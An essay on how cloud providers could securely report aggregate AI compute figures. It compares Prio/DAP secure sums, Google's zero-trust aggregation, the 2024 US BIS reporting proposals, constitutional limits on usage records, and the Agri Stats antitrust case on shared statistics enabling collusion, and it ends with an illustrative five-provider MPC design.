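*Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "validity" from "correctness", since a valid report can still be false. If the allowed range is 0 to 60 seconds, a user who took 30 seconds can report 60 but not a million.

Prio therefore limits how much a false input can distort a total. In the crash example, one browser that submits a false value can shift the total of 2,300 by at most 10, or less than half a percent.

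An attacker can get around this limit by pretending to be many contributors. Five hundred fake browsers that each report 10 crashes add the same 5,000 as before, and every report passes. Fake reports can also threaten privacy, because someone who controls 999 of 1,000 reports can subtract them from the total and work out the last one. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest logins, limits on how often a device may report, and random noise, but they don't require any of these, partly because many programs have no way to identify their users.

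The range proof also does not protect against dishonest servers. Either server can change the total by publishing a false sum, or make an honest one reject a valid report. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh accepted these weaknesses because stronger protection would have made the system slower and less private. They also reasoned that a system has only a few servers, with known administrators, so the others could remove one that misbehaved.

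### Who runs these systems

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, first tried Prio in late 2018. After that succeeded, it planned to use Prio to measure how Firefox applies its lists of blocked trackers. For regular use it needed a second organisation to run a server. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) announced that the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit that runs the web certificate authority Let's Encrypt, would do this through its Divvi Up service. According to Divvi Up, Firefox sends one share to Divvi Up and the other to Mozilla's own server, and Mozilla combines the two sums.

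Firefox users depend mostly on ISRG, since Mozilla both runs a server and receives the total. In Boston, the council likewise held the masks and learned the result. ISRG has a reputation to protect and no obvious use for Firefox users' data.

Mansfeld and Inden (2026), in *A Browser's Perspective*, put Firefox's pool of possible contributors at about 200 million monthly active users, though their figure describes its ordinary telemetry, not the reports that pass through Prio. The private system can count, for example, how many users visit a page that is known not to work properly in Firefox, according to Mozilla's *Data Collection*.

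During the Covid pandemic, phones could warn people who had been near someone infected. The analytics system for these exposure notifications also used Prio's code, according to Lib.rs' *Implementation of the Prio aggregation system core* (2023).

### Two unfinished standards

Two draft internet standards build on Prio. The first, VDAF, by Barnes and colleagues at Cisco, ISRG, Cloudflare and Google, covers the cryptography. The second, the Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP), by Geoghegan and colleagues, sets out how devices and servers exchange messages and requires exactly two servers.

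DAP has taken longer than planned. The working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published its first draft in May 2022 and aimed to submit the protocol for approval by December 2023. The group asked for final comments only in September 2025, according to the history in IETF's *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (2026). That December, the group requested another revision, partly because DAP depends on VDAF, which was also unfinished. The twentieth revision followed in October 2026, and the working group had still not completed its write-up.

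VDAF is closer to publication. A research group at the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the IETF's sister organisation for research, finished its final review in July 2026. IRTF's *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (2026) records that the IRTF's steering group began voting on October 18, and that none of the three members who had voted by October 29 objected.

The cloud providers wouldn't need to wait for either document, because the code already exists. But many revisions of DAP are incompatible with earlier ones, so everyone would have to use the same version.

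### Google's substitute for a second operator

Google has taken a different approach that doesn't need an independent organisation to run a second server. Its earlier protocols, like the banks' protocol, had the drawback that contributors had to respond more than once. This is awkward for phones, which often go offline.

*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a new version in which each phone sends a single encrypted message. Google's server adds up the messages without decrypting them. Small committees of phones hold the pieces of information needed to decrypt the total, which has random noise added. This is similar to SCRAM, where every firm held a share of the key, but only a few phones have to help at any one time.

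The second layer of protection is hardware. The server's program runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Anyone can check that this program matches the code Google published. Gascón and Raykova point out that researchers regularly find ways around such hardware, so they designed the encryption to protect individual reports even if the hardware fails.

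So users no longer have to trust that two organisations won't collude. Instead, they rely on committee phones not to help Google unlock individual reports, with the hardware and the published code as further safeguards. This seems a real improvement over trusting Google's server alone. But the first planned use is SafetyCore, a Google service on Android phones, so Google also writes software for the phones that are supposed to limit its access to individual reports. The "zero-trust" system therefore still requires some trust, though less in any single party.

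The announcement doesn't describe a range check. Proving which program the server runs doesn't show that a phone's number is plausible, so this design doesn't obviously replace Prio's proofs.

Five cloud providers would gain little from choosing a committee, since the committee would include most or all of them. Giving each provider a key share, as SCRAM did, would be simpler. Trusted hardware could still be useful, but the providers would have to agree on whose data center to put it in.

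### Millions of small contributors or five large ones

Unlike Mozilla, cloud providers would know who the contributors are, so digital signatures would be enough to keep out fake providers. But in most other ways, having only a few large contributors makes Prio's protections much weaker.

A range check that allows for Google's estimated 5 million H100-equivalents and some growth might accept any value from 0 to 10 million. A provider with 1 million could then enter 10 million and pass. The error would be 9 million in a total of roughly 14 million.

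The operators could set a narrower range for each provider, based on outside estimates such as Epoch AI's. This would catch a provider that entered its figure in single chips when the others used thousands, a mistake that could have ruined a total in Boston. A provider could still lie, but only within the uncertainty of the outside estimate. If an honest provider's figure fell outside its range, however, the operators would learn from the rejection that the estimate was wrong, which the provider may have wanted to hide. Checking that a figure is true would still require evidence from the data center.

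Mozilla can discard a bad report with little effect on the result, but a compute total without Google would be almost useless. If the operators published that total and then published a second one after Google had corrected its entry, anyone could subtract one from the other and get Google's exact figure. DAP avoids this problem by letting the servers release the result for each batch of reports only once. Five providers would therefore have to finish all their checks and corrections before publishing anything.

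DAP also lets the servers set a minimum number of reports, but Geoghegan and colleagues don't recommend a figure because the right one depends on the data. They say only that reasonable privacy requires a "large number" of contributors.

In August 2026, Stanislav Smyshlyaev, who oversaw the final steps of the VDAF draft, raised the extreme case in which two organisations run the servers and are also the only contributors. A dishonest one can then subtract its own number from the total to find the other's, even though the draft treated one honest server as enough to protect privacy. A week later, a new version of the draft warned in its introduction that a total can itself reveal too much. Its remedy is to add random noise, which works for Mozilla's millions of reports but not for a total from five providers.

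Geoghegan and colleagues also warn that if both servers store their shares unencrypted with the same cloud company, that company can combine the shares and read every report. For a compute total, that company could easily be one of the contributors.

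## US compute-reporting proposals: a government that collects named reports

Prio, SCRAM and Boston's Web-MPC are all designed to prevent anyone from seeing a single contributor's figure. A government can instead order companies to report their figures and promise to keep them confidential. The US Commerce Department proposed rules of this kind for AI compute twice in 2024, and under both, officials would have known who was doing what.

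### The two 2024 proposals

Both proposals followed from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The first was published on January 29, 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It would have required US cloud providers to tell the department whenever a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, and means and source of payment.

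Providers had to file within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. According to Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the New Rules Regulating Infrastructure as a Service* (2024), "knowledge" included being aware that a transaction had very probably happened, so a provider couldn't avoid filing by choosing not to check.

Providers would also have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and the ultimate owners of their accounts, and keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last active. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have had to run the same checks and submit their reports through the provider. The department asked whether companies had privacy-enhancing technologies that could do the checks, but the aim was still to establish who each customer was.

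The second proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), came out in September and dealt with AI developers and the owners of computing clusters. Companies would have had to notify the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) every quarter of any training run of more than 10^26 operations. They would also have had to report acquiring or building any cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and whose machines were connected at over 300 gigabits per second. Both requirements would have covered current activities and those planned within six months.

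At the H100's peak 8-bit speed, such a cluster needs about 50,000 chips. Running continuously at that speed, it would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days.

BIS would then have sent each company questions, with 30 days to answer and seven more for each request for clarification. The questions would have covered the security of the training process, who held the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds and that answering would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

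The proposal also partly defined how to count operations, which a secure sum would need too. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but it didn't specify the precision of the numbers or say whether to include operations that chips repeat to save memory. An H100 does 16-bit operations at about half its 8-bit speed, so the cluster threshold could have meant 50,000 chips at 8-bit precision or 100,000 at 16-bit.

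The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described the rule as applying to cloud providers as well as developers. But a provider would have reported its own clusters under this rule and its foreign customers under the January rule.

### After the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Neither proposal appears to have become a final rule, and it is unclear whether the department formally withdrew them.

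Revoking Biden's order did not remove every legal basis for the two rules. The January proposal took its identity checks from Executive Order 13984, issued in the last days of the first Trump administration. Biden's order added the reports on training runs and the identity checks by foreign resellers. The September proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess the industries that support national defense. An older order had already delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which could in principle ask similar questions again while the Act remains in force.

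BIS had already used the power. On January 26, 2024, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing the most capable models. BIS confirmed in the September proposal that it had collected answers, so the government has gathered named reports on AI development at least once.

As of December 2026, no federal rule appears to require cloud providers to report their customers' training runs or their own total compute. BIS doesn't treat cloud services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), so a foreign company can rent chips that it would need a license to buy. The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill that would let BIS regulate this kind of remote access. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). If it became law, BIS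 could issue licenses for remote access and would presumably want to know who the foreign customer was.

The main bills on advanced AI are aimed at developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and the duties Hashim and colleagues describe fall on the companies that build the models. According to Rep. Obernolte's office, an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act used spending on AI research to determine which developers it covered.

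The SAFE AI Act comes closest to needing compute figures. It would let the government make companies limit the growth of their models' capabilities or of the "inputs" to developing them. Compute is the most obvious input. To enforce a limit on it, officials would need each developer's own figure rather than an industry total.

Other bills would cover the data centers themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report annually to the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The agency would publish the reports except for confidential commercial information. A 2024 version would have made reporting voluntary. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a Senate bill, S.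 5054, that combines disclosure by data centers with changes to their tax breaks.

If the environmental reports included electricity use, analysts could estimate how many chips each site was running. These estimates would reveal far more about individual providers than a securely computed total would, but companies would surely argue that a site's electricity use is confidential.

### Oversight and statistics

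The 2024 proposals were designed for oversight, which requires a regulator to know which company to contact. They would have produced poor statistics, which require every company to answer the same question in the same way. The January proposal left out US customers. The September proposal left out everything below its thresholds, so a provider could have owned 800,000 H100s in twenty separate clusters of 40,000 and reported none of them.

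Like a secure count, named reports from providers would miss a run that a developer had split between two clouds to stay under the threshold. But the September proposal would have required the developer to report the run, because the duty fell on whoever conducted it.

An official could detect the split run from provider reports if the threshold were much lower, say 10^25, because the same customer's name would then appear in two reports. The customer could still avoid detection by using shell companies. A more elaborate MPC protocol could also match customers across clouds and reveal only those above the threshold, but it would be designed to name customers, which a secure sum is meant to avoid.

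| Question | Named reports to a regulator | Secure sum |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is the industry's compute growing? | Only if small users and owners report too | Yes |
| Has anyone crossed a threshold? | Yes, if the right party reports | A count can show how many runs did |
| Who crossed it? | Yes | No |
| Why does one figure look wrong? | Officials can ask the company | Nobody can tell whose figure it is |
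| Can officials ask something new afterwards? | Yes | Only with a new computation that the parties agree to |

The last two rows matter as much as the names. BIS planned to collect a short notification first, choose its questions after reading it, and ask again if the answers were unclear. A masked total doesn't allow this kind of investigation.

A secure sum comes closest to oversight when it counts the runs above a compute threshold. If the count rose from two to five, that might be a good reason for a government to pass a reporting law. But the count wouldn't let the government inspect any of the runs or find out whether one was dangerous.

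### Usage records and customers' content

A reporting rule also affects cloud customers, who may not want the government to know what they are training. In *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Lu (2025) argues that a rule requiring objective usage figures, such as the amount of compute and the length of a run, would probably survive a challenge under the US Constitution, but that one requiring providers to look inside customers' data or models might not.

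Part of the argument concerns the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. Under the "third-party doctrine", people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to somebody else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the numbers a person dials, which the phone company records for its own business, but distinguished them from what the person says on the call. Lu compares compute purchases and usage logs to dialled numbers because providers already keep these records to bill customers and run their machines.

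Customers' data and models are more like the conversation. The three largest clouds let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys, so the provider can't read it. Lu compares this to locking a briefcase, which can create a reasonable expectation of privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is closer to writing in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected. Lu answers that nobody can guess a key the way anyone can learn a language, and adds that the Supreme Court has since given data on mobile phones stronger protection. No court has settled whether encrypting data in the cloud creates a reasonable expectation of privacy.

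The other part concerns the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts usually allow the government to make businesses disclose facts that are uncontroversial and not too burdensome to report. Lu thinks a record of when a run took place and how much compute it used would qualify. A provider's opinion on whether a model could assist cyberattacks probably wouldn't, and an order to write software that breaks a customer's encryption would probably count as compelled speech.

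Lu mainly criticizes the January 2024 proposal, which covered models based on what they might be capable of but didn't say how anyone would determine this. The criticism is fair but incomplete, because the department had promised to publish technical conditions. If those conditions had simply set a number of operations, providers could have applied them without opening a customer's files.

The distinction between records and content seems sound, and it weakens a possible constitutional argument for MPC. If the government can lawfully collect each provider's chip-hours by name, the Constitution doesn't require it to use cryptography. The case for hiding the figures would then depend on commercial secrecy and security. Finer categories could be harder to defend than plain chip-hours, because a provider that can't see its customers' work has to guess which hours were training and which were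 inference.

Lu also concedes that a safer scheme may be less useful because regulators receive less information, and that compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger.

### A collector that sees the figures and publishes totals

A much older arrangement falls between named oversight and a secure sum. One trusted office collects each company's figure in confidence and publishes only totals, so the adding clerk from the first example would be a real person.

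BIS already has much of what it would need to collect these reports. At the request of the military and other agencies, it surveys industries that matter to national security about their production, employment, investment, supply chains and finances. It uses the answers to compare companies' performance with the rest of their industry and to find where US manufacturing is weakening. The Defense Production Act forbids the government to disclose what a company submits unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defense. BIS could survey compute in the same way and publish only the industry totals.

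Such an office would do several things better than MPC. It could phone a provider that had entered its count in single chips instead of thousands, and compare a figure with last quarter's or with the company's electricity bills. It could notice that two providers had counted the same rented chips. If the set of contributors changed, it could recalculate the growth rate for those that had stayed. It could also withhold a total that came almost entirely from Google.

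With five contributors, a survey would also be cheap. BIS's 330 hours per company were for a much longer list of questions.

The totals would be no safer than those from a secure sum. A provider could still subtract its own figure, and competition law would apply to whatever the office published. The two approaches differ in who can see the individual figures before publication and what they might do with them later.

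The American example is less reassuring because BIS both surveys industry and enforces export controls on AI chips, so it isn't a neutral statistical office. All three of the main AI bills would put the new regulator in the same department as BIS. In September 2024, BIS proposed collecting the reports under its existing approval for industry surveys, and it saw no need to change the overall estimate of the surveys' burden. A provider that had trusted BIS with production figures would then have received questions about its security and its models through the same channel. A separate statistical office with no enforcement powers would be easier to trust, but a later law could still give its files to a regulator.

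Securing the files is another problem. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it, while proposing that companies send their initial notifications by email. A better system could replace email, but it would still hold every provider's figures in one place. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warned that such a collection would be a target for spies and thieves.

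If the providers trust a collector, MPC adds fairly little. It removes the single store of figures, along with the legal liability that kept third parties from holding Boston's payroll data. It also prevents officials from quietly reusing old submissions for a new purpose. But it leaves everyone unable to correct mistakes or ask follow-up questions, and for a quarterly statistic from five companies, that loss probably outweighs the benefits.

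MPC is more useful if no such collector exists, for example because the providers expect the office to become their regulator. The providers might also be in different countries and refuse to report to each other's governments. Flood and colleagues suggested MPC for a similar problem among bank supervisors from several countries.

Even then, the cryptography can't keep the figures from a determined government. The Defense Production Act allows the president to demand information by regulation or subpoena, so an official who can't work out Microsoft's figure from the total can still order Microsoft to hand over its records. But Microsoft would know about the order and could challenge it in court, whereas an agency that already held the figures could use them without Microsoft knowing.

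## Agri Stats: shared statistics that rivals could use to coordinate

The providers will see the total whether a government office or a cryptographic protocol adds up the figures, and they could use it to collude in the competition-law sense, by keeping prices up or output down together instead of competing. They can do this without knowing any single rival's figure. This differs from collusion in cryptography, where parties pool what they know to uncover someone else's input.

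The most relevant American case concerns Agri Stats, an Indiana company founded in 1985 that collected data from US chicken, pork and turkey processors and sold them reports comparing their businesses. The Justice Department sued it in September 2023, and six states joined the suit that November. The Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) reprints the complaint and the settlement the two sides reached before trial.

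### What the processors could see

Agri Stats took its data directly from meat processors' accounting systems, audited it, converted it to common measures and sent it back in reports hundreds of pages long. A processor had to contribute complete data to receive the reports. Supermarkets and restaurants couldn't buy them. The subscribers accounted for at least 90% of US broiler chicken, at least 80% of pork and about 90% of turkey.

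One weekly report showed a processor that its price for a certain pack of marinated drumsticks ranked seventh among eight sellers, and how much revenue it was losing by charging less than the average. A processor in that position can raise its price with little fear of losing customers, because nearly every alternative costs more. The government alleged that Tyson used the reports this way and raised the average price of its supermarket chicken packs by over 20% between January 2010 and May 2012. Executives at several processors couldn't recall using the reports to cut a price to win customers.

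Many reports gave figures for individual plants, with line numbers in place of names. According to the complaint, this did little to hide the plants' identities. Each report listed the companies and plants it covered, and a Butterball employee boasted of being able to name the companies in one turkey ranking "with 100% certainty". Someone who recognised a plant from one unusual feature could find it in the other books by matching its figures, some of which ran to four decimal places. Tyson held regular meetings to identify its pork competitors, which it called the "naming process". The government also alleged that Agri Stats knew about this and did nothing to stop it.

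A secure sum would have prevented most of this. It would also have left nobody able to tell Cargill, as an Agri Stats account manager did in 2016, how its ground turkey prices at named supermarkets compared with other suppliers' prices.

But the weekly Freezer Inventory Report gave processors only the combined weight of each cut of chicken in their freezers. In March 2011, after the report had shown six weeks of falling stocks, the chief executive of Mountaire Farms wrote in an email that his sales people should raise prices because "the tide has turned". Secure multiparty computation could have produced the same totals without revealing any processor's own stocks, and he would have had the same reason to raise prices.

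### The defence and the settlement

Agri Stats denied wrongdoing. Its president, Eric Scholer, said that its data had made chicken production more efficient, and that chicken prices had fallen significantly since the company's founding while supply had grown several-fold (Neeley, 2026, *DOJ Settles Agri Stats Antitrust Case*). His point about benchmarking is fair, but prices can fall for decades and still be higher than they would have been with more competition.

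The government's best evidence came from how prices changed after Agri Stats stopped some of its reports. The company suspended its pork and turkey reports in late 2019 because of private lawsuits. The government's economist, Marc Rysman, estimated that pork prices then fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%, after accounting for other influences. He also found that bacon prices rose by over 20% when Agri Stats began reporting on bacon and fell by about 8.6% when it stopped.

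These effects are large, but no trial tested them, and the pandemic disrupted meat plants within months of the 2019 suspension. They also reflect the whole service, including detailed price comparisons and sales advice, so they don't show how much harm an industry total does by itself.

Judge John Tunheim refused in February 2026 to decide the case without a trial because "numerous fact issues" remained, according to MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026). The two sides filed a settlement on May 7, without any admission by Agri Stats. The settlement bans the sales reports, rankings, lists of participants and most figures for individual companies or plants. Agri Stats may keep reporting averages and totals, with limits on their age and makeup, but must let anyone in the United States buy most of them. A subsidiary may also continue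 its less detailed price reports, which buyers could already get.

As of December 2026, the court doesn't appear to have entered the final judgment, but an interim order has bound Agri Stats to the judgment's terms since May 18. Some critics wanted a trial. Agri-Pulse's *Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting* quotes one, Hepner, who thought the government could have won and said it was "failing to confront the risk of collusion" from such exchanges.

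He may have been wrong about winning. US courts usually judge information exchange by weighing its harms against its benefits. In July 2026 an Illinois judge, in a private case, ruled for the turkey processors on the claims that require this weighing and sent the claims of outright price-fixing to trial, according to A&O Shearman's *Federal Judge Rules On Summary Judgment And Sends Turkey Price-Fixing Claims* (2026). Settlements involving six turkey producers, worth about $90 million, received final approval in November (PYMNTS's *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements* (2026)).

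### How a total can keep capacity down

A small invented market shows why a total matters. Suppose five providers with no costs rent out identical capacity. The price per unit is $120 minus $1 for every unit the industry offers.

| | Capacity of each provider | Price | Quarterly profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five compete | 20 | $20 | $400 |
| All five hold back | 12 | $60 | $720 |
| Four hold back, one expands | 12 for the four, 36 for the one | $36 | $432 for the four, $1,296 for the one |

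All five benefit from holding back, but any one of them could earn $576 more per quarter by expanding while the others hold back. If the others notice after one quarter and go back to competing, its profit drops to $400 per quarter, $320 less than it earned by holding back. Two quarters of this cost it $640, more than the $576 it gained. If the others take a year to notice, it gains $2,304, and they would have to compete for more than seven quarters to cancel that gain. So the sooner the companies see the total, the easier it is for them to keep holding back together.

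Even without a total, the four would see the price fall from $60 to $36. But weak demand could also explain the drop, and a firm that mistakenly blamed a rival would start a needless price war. The total shows whether a rival expanded, though not which one, and the others can respond without knowing who it was.

Using a shared total to coordinate works much better in a concentrated industry. If one of five equal providers doubled its capacity, the total would rise by 20%, which everybody would notice. With a hundred equal providers, the total would rise by only 1%.

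The providers wouldn't need an agreement to coordinate, either. In 2009 the head of Sanderson Farms told investors that his company had no reason to increase production, since Agri Stats data showed that "nobody's going to ramp up". He was watching the number of breeder chicks, which predicts the supply of chicken months ahead because the chicks take about six months to start laying eggs.

### A quarterly compute total

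Google could subtract its own 5 million H100-equivalents from the five hyperscalers' total of roughly 14 million and learn that the other four had about 9 million. At the industry's recent growth rate, those four would have about 12 million a quarter later. If Google calculated from the next total that they still had 9 million, it would know that they had almost stopped building, and might decide it could safely postpone one of its own orders.

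This seems unlikely at the moment. World capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so the providers are hardly limiting supply, and one that learned it was falling behind might well build faster. New data centers take a long time to build, so the others couldn't respond within a quarter the way they do in the invented market, though they could cut prices at once if they had idle chips. The risk would be greater in a slump, when providers had more chips than they could rent out and each was wondering whether the others would discount.

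Rivals would learn only a little from an exact total of installed capacity, because outsiders can already estimate it. They would learn much more from a total of chip-hours used, especially alongside total capacity, because the difference shows how many chips are idle. Idle chips are spare supply, like frozen stock in the meat industry. When there are fewer of them, every provider knows that customers have few alternatives and that it can charge more. Unfortunately, chip-hours would also give governments the most new information.

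Planned capacity would be worse still. Chip orders and building plans are the equivalent of breeder chicks, so a total should leave them out.

A public compute total could also help competition. A start-up that learned that a third of the industry's chips were idle could hold out for a discount, and a company thinking of entering the market could judge whether there was room for it. Meat buyers had no comparable information. In the Justice Department's announcement of the settlement, its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, called it a red flag when companies find information too sensitive for the wider market but not for their closest competitors. A public compute total would not raise that red flag, because the wider market would see it too.

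Even if the total were published, customers would know only the 14 million, while Google would also know the 9 million. The five firms in the invented market could also monitor each other just as well through a public total as through a private one. Customers would get some benefit from publication, which may or may not outweigh the harm from that monitoring.

### The old safe harbour and the present rules

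In the 1990s, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued health care guidelines describing surveys that they would normally not challenge, and for years lawyers in other industries used the same tests. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each statistic needed at least five contributors, none of which could account for more than 25% of it, and it had to be impossible to identify any contributor's figures from the result.

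The Justice Department withdrew the guidelines in February 2023, and the commission followed in July. Agri Stats would have failed the guidelines' tests anyway, because some of its prices were only a week old and came from only two processors. The settlement is now a rough guide to what the department will tolerate, though it binds only Agri Stats. The settlement's limits on contributors apply to reports that cover at least half of US sales.

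| | Former safe harbour | Agri Stats settlement | Compute total for the five hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of contributors | 5 | 3 | 5 take part |
| Largest contributor's share | At most 25% | At most 70% | About 35% |
| Age of the data | Over 3 months | At least 45 days on average, and 90 days after a production decision | Up to the providers |
| Collector | Third party | Agri Stats, with a monitor | Depends on the protocol |

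The 35% is Google's share of the five companies' total, since Epoch AI estimates that Google has about 25% of world compute and the five together have 71%. Adding more providers would barely solve this, because even a total that included every owner in the world would only just meet the old test. If a smaller cloud provider replaced Meta, Google's share would be above 35%.

The compute total would easily meet the settlement's 70% limit. It would also meet the stricter rule for new categories in the subsidiary's price reports, which requires at least five processors, none with more than 50% of sales. But the department negotiated these limits for the meat industry, and providers couldn't rely on them as a safe harbour.

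That leaves the United States with the Sherman Act's general ban on agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The department writes in the settlement papers in the Federal Register that it judges information exchanges case by case. It is more concerned when the information covers prices, output or costs, and when the information is detailed, recent and reliable. It warns that even averages and anonymous figures can harm competition.

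Article 101 of the European Union's main treaty bans agreements and coordinated conduct that restrict competition. Under the European Commission's guidelines, revised in 2023, whether companies may share information also depends on how sensitive, detailed, recent and public it is. The guidelines treat exchanges of individual companies' current or future production capacity as especially serious, and in some cases as unlawful without proof of an effect on the market. Properly aggregated figures are much less likely to cause legal problems, but the guidelines set no minimum number of contributors. A total covering only five well-known companies, one of them with a third of the capacity, is a borderline case.

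### What cryptography leaves open

MPC addresses only part of a competition authority's concern, because the authority would also ask what the providers could do with the result, regardless of how they computed it.

Better cryptography makes the problem worse in one respect, because it makes the figures more reliable. The department considers reliable figures a danger because firms coordinate more easily when they trust them, and it objected that Agri Stats' audits kept processors from hiding information from each other. Range proofs and audits of a compute total would do the same for cloud providers. Governments need accurate figures, so the providers can't drop these checks. They have to prevent coordination by limiting what they publish and when.

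Delaying the data makes coordination harder, but it helps less for compute than for meat. Under the settlement, March data can't appear before May 1. By then most of the chicken has been sold, but the chips in a March capacity total are still running. The department notes that data several months old may still be current where contracts last six months or a year, and large cloud contracts often last longer. A year's delay would be much safer. At the recent growth rate, a three-month-old total is about 26% below current capacity and a year-old one about 70% below. Governments could still study the trend from delayed totals, but they would learn about sudden changes late.

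The providers should also wait to run the computation until the total is due for publication. If they computed it in April and released it in October, they would have six months with fresh data that would be old by the time the public got it.

Publishing only coarse figures would sacrifice less useful information. Rounding the total to the nearest million H100-equivalents would still show a rise from 14 to 19 million in a quarter, but would usually hide one provider's decision to add or postpone 200,000. Breaking the total down by region, chip type or kind of customer would give providers something closer to the detailed product categories that meat processors used to find room for price increases. Governments that want to know who lacks access to compute would have to do without some of that detail, or receive it later.

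Everyone should get the result free and at the same time, which rules out protocols in which one provider sees the total first. The providers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Ideally, they would ask before their engineers meet to design the system, because a competition lawyer would want to supervise even a discussion among competitors about how to measure their capacity.

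## A secure compute total for five cloud providers

Suppose five cloud providers agree to publish, once a quarter, the combined number of chip-hours used for large training runs on their machines. This illustrative design draws on the precedents, and the providers' figures are invented. Providers A to E enter 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 million H100-equivalent hours, so the total should be 100 million. That is small for the industry. About 46,000 H100s running nonstop would use that many hours in a quarter, and the five hyperscalers had the equivalent of about 14 million H100s at the end of 2025.

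### From five entries to one total

The providers first have to agree on what counts as a large run. A threshold in chip-hours is easier to apply than one in operations, because a count of operations depends on the precision of the numbers and on whether repeated work counts. Lawmakers do use operations. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10^25 operations and that California's SB 53 applies above 10^26. The example uses a threshold of 4 million H100-equivalent hours, roughly what 10^25 8-bit operations take on chips running at a third of their peak speed.

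The providers also have to agree on which hours to count. *Governing Through the Cloud* distinguishes the compute available to a customer from the compute the customer used. A provider can calculate the first from which chips it assigned and for how long, but it needs hardware measurements for the second. Assigned hours are cruder because they include idle time, but they are better for a total that will be audited because they come straight from billing records, which customers can hardly alter.

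Provider A, for example, might have rented out 10,000 chips, each 2.3 times as fast as an H100, for one 1,000-hour run and 17,000 H100s for another. Its total would be 23 + 17 = 40 million H100-hours.

A run that starts in December and ends in February could fall below the threshold in both quarters. The providers can avoid this by counting all of a run's hours in the quarter when it ends.

Each provider then splits its entry into three random-looking shares and sends one to each of three operators. The figures in the table are in millions, and the arithmetic is modulo 1,000.

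| | Entry | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Operator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 40 | 512 | 877 | 651 |
| Provider B | 25 | 304 | 96 | 625 |
| Provider C | 20 | 731 | 448 | 841 |
| Provider D | 10 | 69 | 583 | 358 |
| Provider E | 5 | 926 | 215 | 864 |
| Sum modulo 1,000 | 100 | 542 | 219 | 339 |

The three operators' sums add up to 1,100, which is 100 modulo 1,000. All three shares are needed to recover an entry, so one honest operator is enough to keep the entries secret. The Danish auction's two-of-three threshold would let the computation continue if an operator were lost, but the providers here could instead re-enter their figures from their own records.

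As in Prio, each provider also attaches a range proof that its entry is between 0 and 100 million chip-hours. This would stop provider E from entering its 5 million chip-hours as 300 million chip-minutes.

Each operator should publish a commitment to its sum before any of them reveals one. Otherwise, the last to reveal could choose the total, as in the three-bank protocol. The operators then check that all five providers have entered a figure, every range proof has passed, nobody is waiting to make a correction, and the release date has arrived. If so, they reveal their sums, and everyone learns the total of 100 million at the same time.

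The providers have to agree on this list before they enter their figures, because a provider that could veto the result after seeing it would block any total it disliked. If one provider withdraws before then, the operators should publish nothing that quarter. If they published a total for the other four, a later total for all five would expose the missing figure.

### Knowing what a job is

A provider knows how many chips a customer rented but may not know what the customer did with them. The simplest clue is the size of the order, since few customers need tens of thousands of closely connected chips for weeks unless they are training a large model. Providers can also look at how busy the chips are and how they exchange data. *Governing Through the Cloud* reports that cloud companies often already collect this information to improve their service.

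In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier that recognises training from readings such as power and temperature. It is 98.2% accurate, missing about 1% of training and wrongly flagging about 3% of other work. Even errors this small can distort a total. Suppose the five clouds also ran 300 million hours of large inference jobs. If the same error rates applied to hours, the classifier would miss about 1 million hours of training and count about 9 million hours of inference as training, so the total would be about 108 million hours instead of 100 million. The overcount would grow with the amount of inference.

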